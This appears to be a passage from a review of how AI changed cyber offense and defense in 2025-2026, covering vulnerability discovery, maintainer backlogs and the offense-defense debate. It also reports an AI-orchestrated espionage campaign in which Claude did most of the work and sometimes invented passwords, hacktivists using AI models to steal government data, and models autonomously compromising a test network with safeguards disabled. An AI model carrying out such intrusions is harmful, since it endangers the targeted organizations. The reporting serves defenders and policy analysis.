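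The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 organizations with access to Mythos Preview, the number of published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and searching much harder turns up more flaws even with an older tool. The software library curl allowed a fairer comparison because its developers had already run several AI scanners on its heavily audited code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

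Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage lay more in judging severity and raising fewer false alarms. A model that can write a working exploit can reduce false alarms by proving that a suspected flaw is real before anyone has to look at it. When looking for flaws, this partly solves the false-alarm problem that Brumley described for intrusion detection, where no such proof is available.

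In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it simply untrue that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities better than other models did, and he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic said that publishing details before users had installed the patches would put them at risk. That is a sound reason for delay, but the delay left outsiders with little to check in the first months. The curl result supports Schneier on finding flaws, though not on exploiting them.

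### The load on people

Musser and Garriott's first test for "transformative" technology is whether it has lowered the number of threats that need a human response, and kept it down. In vulnerability work, the load went up. Anthropic wrote in May that progress, once limited by how fast people could find flaws, now depended on how fast they could verify, report and patch them. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

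By November the gap between findings and fixes was much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its open-source work, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

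VulnCheck, a security company, also traced 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. That implies nearly 90,000 entries from all sources in a little over ten months. Attackers were known to have exploited two of the 442. Most of the flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have fixed them before attackers could use them.

These figures leave out a lot. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review that compared VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own figures, found that part of the criticism came from a misreading. It also noted that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own products, those fixes never appear in the public record. Anthropic had said in May that it was probably missing some open-source patches too, because maintainers don't always announce them, and that many patches would arrive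 after the usual 90 days. For the flaws it reported that spring, the 90 days ended well before November.

Companies fixed vulnerabilities much faster in code they owned and paid people to maintain. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning a company's own software, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and someone has to check and explain an outsider's report before anyone can act on it. The backlog is therefore partly due to a shortage of maintainers, which better scanners make more obvious but don't relieve.

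A flaw in a program is also not yet a threat in Musser and Garriott's sense. Patching it now could prevent attacks that would otherwise have needed a response later. Whether the extra work of 2026 saves more work later depends on how many flaws are left to find. Withers considered the supply of flaws effectively inexhaustible in sufficiently complex software, at least as people currently write it. The first curl result is evidence against this, since a stronger model found little in code that other tools had already searched, but curl is small and unusually well maintained. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) allowed that AI might make defense fundamentally stronger in the longer term, given sustained investment and coordination.

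The evidence is thinner for the teams that watch networks. The Copilot and phishing trials measured how quickly and accurately people worked on set tasks, not how long intruders went unnoticed in real networks or whether any company could manage with fewer analysts. There is even less evidence on automated response. Among the tests that Epoch AI collected, only one was specifically about defense, and it tested how well models write rules for detecting attacks, which is a step before responding to one. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that is a single case, and people were also involved. None of this contradicts Musser and Garriott's doubt that ML would soon take over the high-level decisions in an incident.

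### Changes in practice

The other half of the definition is whether the technology has meaningfully altered how defenders work. For people who write and maintain software, it probably had by late 2026. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, told customers that the newest models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. One of its releases contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic also reported in May that Oracle, a large business software company, was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster.

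The customs for disclosing vulnerabilities were also under strain. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainers in private and waits, often 90 days, before publishing it. In an open-source project, however, the public may be able to see discussion of a bug, or the code that fixes it, before most users have installed the update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. Maintainers would then have to release fixes faster. In May, Anthropic also advised software companies to release fixes faster, noting that this was not new advice.

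Experts were still needed, but for different parts of the job. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, according to early users, much depended on how well people directed the models and checked the results. Chris Traynor, a penetration tester quoted by the technology news site SecurityBrief, expected AI scanners to find flaws too complex for older tools, but also to produce a lot of output that nobody could act on and experts would have to sort through. Anthropic adjusted its own program accordingly, planning in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to move its support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

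Musser and Garriott had thought ML might matter most by giving more organizations a defense they had gone without. Their example was honeypots, but code review better illustrates what followed. An open-source project with a few volunteers could rarely pay for a professional audit, but in 2026 it might receive one without asking. Musser and Garriott had also warned, in an appendix, that few companies could afford to build large language models, so access would depend on the owners' decisions. Anthropic chose the roughly 50 initial partners for Project Glasswing. For the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software.

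## Does AI favor attackers or defenders? The 2021 answer and its successors

A model that finds flaws for a program's maintainers can also find them for an attacker. In 2021, Musser and Garriott expected neither attackers nor defenders to gain a clear overall advantage from ML, because most of the applications they reviewed were dual-use in this way.

Fuzzing and penetration testing are obvious examples, because attackers also want to know where a program or network is weak. Attackers can use other defensive tools less directly. If a model predicts which vulnerabilities attackers are likely to use, and defenders patch those first, attackers can use the same predictions to choose vulnerabilities the model rated unlikely. The more they do this, the less the model's training data resembles current attacks, and the worse its predictions become.

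Some applications did favor one side. Musser and Garriott expected text generation to favor attackers, who could use it to write fluent, personal spearphishing messages or to fake voice recordings. Defenders could build chatbots to mislead scammers, but only in reaction to a scam. Detection and honeypots favored defenders, since attackers have little need to detect their own attacks.

Arguably more applications were of this defensive kind, but Musser and Garriott did not predict that defenders would gain an advantage. They cautioned in a footnote that better detection favors defense only if the detectors are also harder to evade, and they were not sure that the newer ML detectors were.

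The advantage defenders get from data about their own networks was also greatest at companies that collected a lot of it, so even in 2021 the answer probably differed between a large bank and a small shop.

### Many balances

"Offense-defense balance" can mean several things. Withers defined it mainly by the resources each side needs to succeed, and noted that it varies with the particular attacker and defender. A traditional rule of thumb for land warfare is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Scholars still disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though many people believe they do. Estimates of what a cyberattack costs differ by a factor of a million.

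Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, tried to cover the whole question in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). He collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage and nine that defense does, then added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis had assembled. He considered how each might change as AI advanced from the tools of the time to systems that break what now look like hard limits.

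AI can strengthen both the argument that attackers have the advantage and the argument that defenders do. Attackers need only one success, and AI lets them make more attempts. But an intruder may have to get through every layer of a network's defenses, and AI could help a short-staffed company run more layers. Lohn identified 44 likely effects but reached no overall answer.

Lohn's shorter policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), explains why with a thought experiment in which AI makes all cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders spend far more than attackers, so they would save more money. But attackers could use their savings to attack more often, and those attacks might steal more data while disabling fewer critical systems. Whether defenders had gained would depend on whether one counted money, stolen data or disruption.

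Lohn argued that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it did their routine work reliably and if they kept up with the discovery of new vulnerabilities and tactics. Reliability matters more to defenders because a faulty patch can cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. Defenders also control the network, so they can require a person's approval before anyone deletes important files. They can run powerful models on large servers, while an intruder has to work with limited computing power or risk setting off an alarm by sending data outside.

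Lohn worried most about AI becoming very good at finding new vulnerabilities or inventing new tactics. Mythos Preview brought about part of that scenario within a year. The backlog of unpatched flaws that followed suggests many open-source projects were not keeping up.

### Why attackers might gain

In September 2025 Withers judged that AI had helped defenders on balance so far, because it let them watch more activity and respond to attacks as they happened. He gave three reasons why this might not last.

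One was the cost of running the best models. Older security tools needed little computing power, so a company could use them everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough AI search of one program costs $1,000. A company with 5,000 programs would have to spend $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick ten and spend $10,000. The same imbalance already exists with human experts, since no company can afford to have them examine everything.

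Withers also expected AI to automate entire attacks. A sophisticated operation can take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to time an attack to support an army. He thought this was one reason cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Software that could carry out the whole operation would remove much of this delay and also leave people less time to calm a crisis.

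His remaining reason was that attackers can tolerate more errors. If a defender's AI shuts down the wrong server, the company has damaged itself. An attacker whose AI fails can often try another target, and some attackers do not care whom else they harm.

Jessica Ji made a related argument on the Claroty podcast in the summer of 2026, when she said that the balance tilted "somewhat in favor of the offense right now." She said AI agents could carry out more steps of an attack by themselves than six months or a year earlier. Hacking groups could adopt new models quickly, but a defender could not simply connect one to a network and expect it to work, because it might break other systems. Defense also depends on the organization. Ji had heard that AI companies offering to help defenders first had to find out whom to talk to, and then hold seminars on what AI could do.

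Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Ji and Chismon described how quickly each side could put AI to use at the time. Withers's point about errors might apply for longer, because a company will always have more to lose from breaking its own network than an intruder does.

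### Why defenders might gain

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026), who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the most serious conflicts. An attacker has to enter and manipulate a system without being noticed, which takes deception, while a defender has to detect the attack. Maschmeyer argued that current AI models are good at detection, which depends on finding patterns, but poor at deception, which takes originality.

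He distinguished efficiency from effectiveness. Automation makes attackers more efficient by letting them do more in less time. It does much less to make them effective, meaning able to break in reliably, avoid detection and achieve their goals. It might even make the most skilled hackers less effective, because their work would become more predictable and include the model's mistakes. Defenders become both more efficient and more effective.

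Maschmeyer called this difference the "Automation Gap" and expected it to grow with the stakes, because an organization with a lot to lose is usually large, and a large network produces more data for a model to learn from. This extends Musser and Garriott's argument about data from individual companies to conflict between states. Maschmeyer expected such conflict to become less intense, except that if ordinary cyberattacks become too difficult, a government may gamble on a more dramatic one and escalate a conflict by accident.

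Maschmeyer's evidence included Xbow, an AI system that topped the leaderboard on HackerOne, a bug-hunting site, in June 2025. It had submitted nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, but a security researcher who examined its record thought many were fairly basic. Maschmeyer saw this as a gain in efficiency more than effectiveness.

The theory holds only if both sides keep adopting AI, defenders patch the flaws they find, and the models keep the limitations of current LLMs. Maschmeyer's article came out on April 8, 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so he was writing before the evidence that models had become much better at exploitation.

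### What attackers did with AI

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called the "first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign," according to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations. People chose the targets and built the system, and the AI then did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

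Maschmeyer thought the campaign fitted his theory. The campaign relied almost entirely on known tools, which a well-equipped defender can detect, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Hackers who needed to get into one particular organization would probably have failed. He also noted that Anthropic had an interest in making its product look powerful, and that other researchers had criticized its report for leaving out technical details.

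But a low success rate matters less to attackers who can choose among many victims. If, for example, three of 30 attempts succeed, the same method used against 3,000 similar organizations would compromise about 300. The campaign was therefore better evidence of a threat to organizations in general than to any well-defended one. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2025) similarly agreed that AI agents could not yet hack the hardest targets, such as nuclear command systems with no internet connection.

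Lohn was more worried. In May he thought layered defenses, a strategy known as defense in depth, looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was warning in an op-ed that such attackers could undermine the strategy, according to a summary of CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

Suppose an intruder has to get past three layers of defense, each of which stops 90 percent of attempts. A break-in takes about 1,000 tries on average if every failure sends the intruder back to the start, but only about 30 if the intruder can keep each gain and go on testing the next layer. Layers therefore work best when defenders notice the failed attempts and remove the intruder.

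In February 2026 a small group of hacktivists used Claude and ChatGPT to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. Maschmeyer again saw AI making people with limited resources more efficient. The hackers had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts. A month earlier, another group had stolen over 15 times as much data from the same government by traditional means. The amount of data is a poor measure of how hard either theft was, but the comparison shows that human hackers could steal that much without AI.

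For months, officials saw more evidence of AI in patching than in attacks. In September, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned at the start of November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its core in one month.

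Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because capable open models were widely available. However, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. This is close to what Maschmeyer predicted for poorly defended targets. The rise does not show how much the total number of attacks grew, since some attackers may have added AI to attacks they would have carried out anyway.

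Attackers also used AI for phishing, as Musser and Garriott had expected. Just Security listed better phishing emails among the malicious uses that preceded the 2025 campaign. This confirms the direction of the forecast but doesn't show how many more people the emails fooled. Musser and Garriott had treated text generation and the search for software flaws as separate technologies, and thought only text generation tended to favor attackers. By 2026 the same general-purpose models did both, and officials' most urgent warnings were about software flaws.

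### The hardest simulated network

The best evidence of what AI could do against a stronger network came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reported tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left any way in.

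Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no security staff were watching the network. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra against a real company would face the safeguards and possibly an active security team.

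The result still counts against part of Maschmeyer's theory. He argued that models struggle to come up with original attacks, but these models found routes that nobody had planted and did original security research. The test didn't address his main claim that defenders will tend to notice automated intruders, because it had no defenders. Repeating it with an experienced team on duty would give much better evidence of whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

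The low price also weakens Withers's argument about cost, at least for a network like this one. A company could pay $168 to attack its own network before someone else did. It would then have to fix whatever the test revealed, which takes staff and may mean shutting down systems the business needs. The NCSC responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

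### The race to patch PHP

Outside the laboratory, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. They reported two critical flaws, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

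Defenders did fairly well in those five days. They found the flaws first, and the decoys, a kind of honeypot, gave them early evidence of attacks. But even without a mass attack, some websites became harder to use. Lohn had anticipated this kind of problem when he wrote that defenders can always withdraw a service they can't protect, so a shift toward offense can do harm even if nobody attacks.

### Who gains, and for how long

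Attackers may have an advantage only while defenders are still learning to use AI. A commentary from RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, compared the situation with the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm. Attackers adopted the tools, but serious defenders also began using them to test their own security, and the disruption was often greatest before defenders did so.

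Some governments were trying to shorten the delay. In July 2026 the NCSC announced plans for a system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, as reported in The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. It could help with Ji's problem of adoption, though its designers would still have to ensure that the agents' repairs broke nothing.

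Small organizations may remain at a disadvantage for longer. In the past, the scarcity of skilled attackers gave them some protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites research that found it took about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Few criminals would spend that long on a small firm if a richer target was available. AI reduces the effort required, which makes many more small targets worth attacking.

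Maschmeyer expected these organizations to suffer most because they cannot afford advanced AI defenses. Lohn thought they might benefit more than large companies from AI that checks code and settings, since large companies already employ experts to do this. Both could be right, because a small firm gains if its software supplier finds and installs the fixes, but may be worse off if it has to buy, configure and supervise its own AI defenses.

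The longer-term balance also depends on how developers build software. Lohn recommended more funding for ways to install patches without shutting systems down and for provably secure software, whose developers can show mathematically that it lacks certain kinds of flaws. An attacker's model, however capable, could not find a flaw that the proof had ruled out. Developers had so far produced only a few small pieces of software and hardware to that standard.
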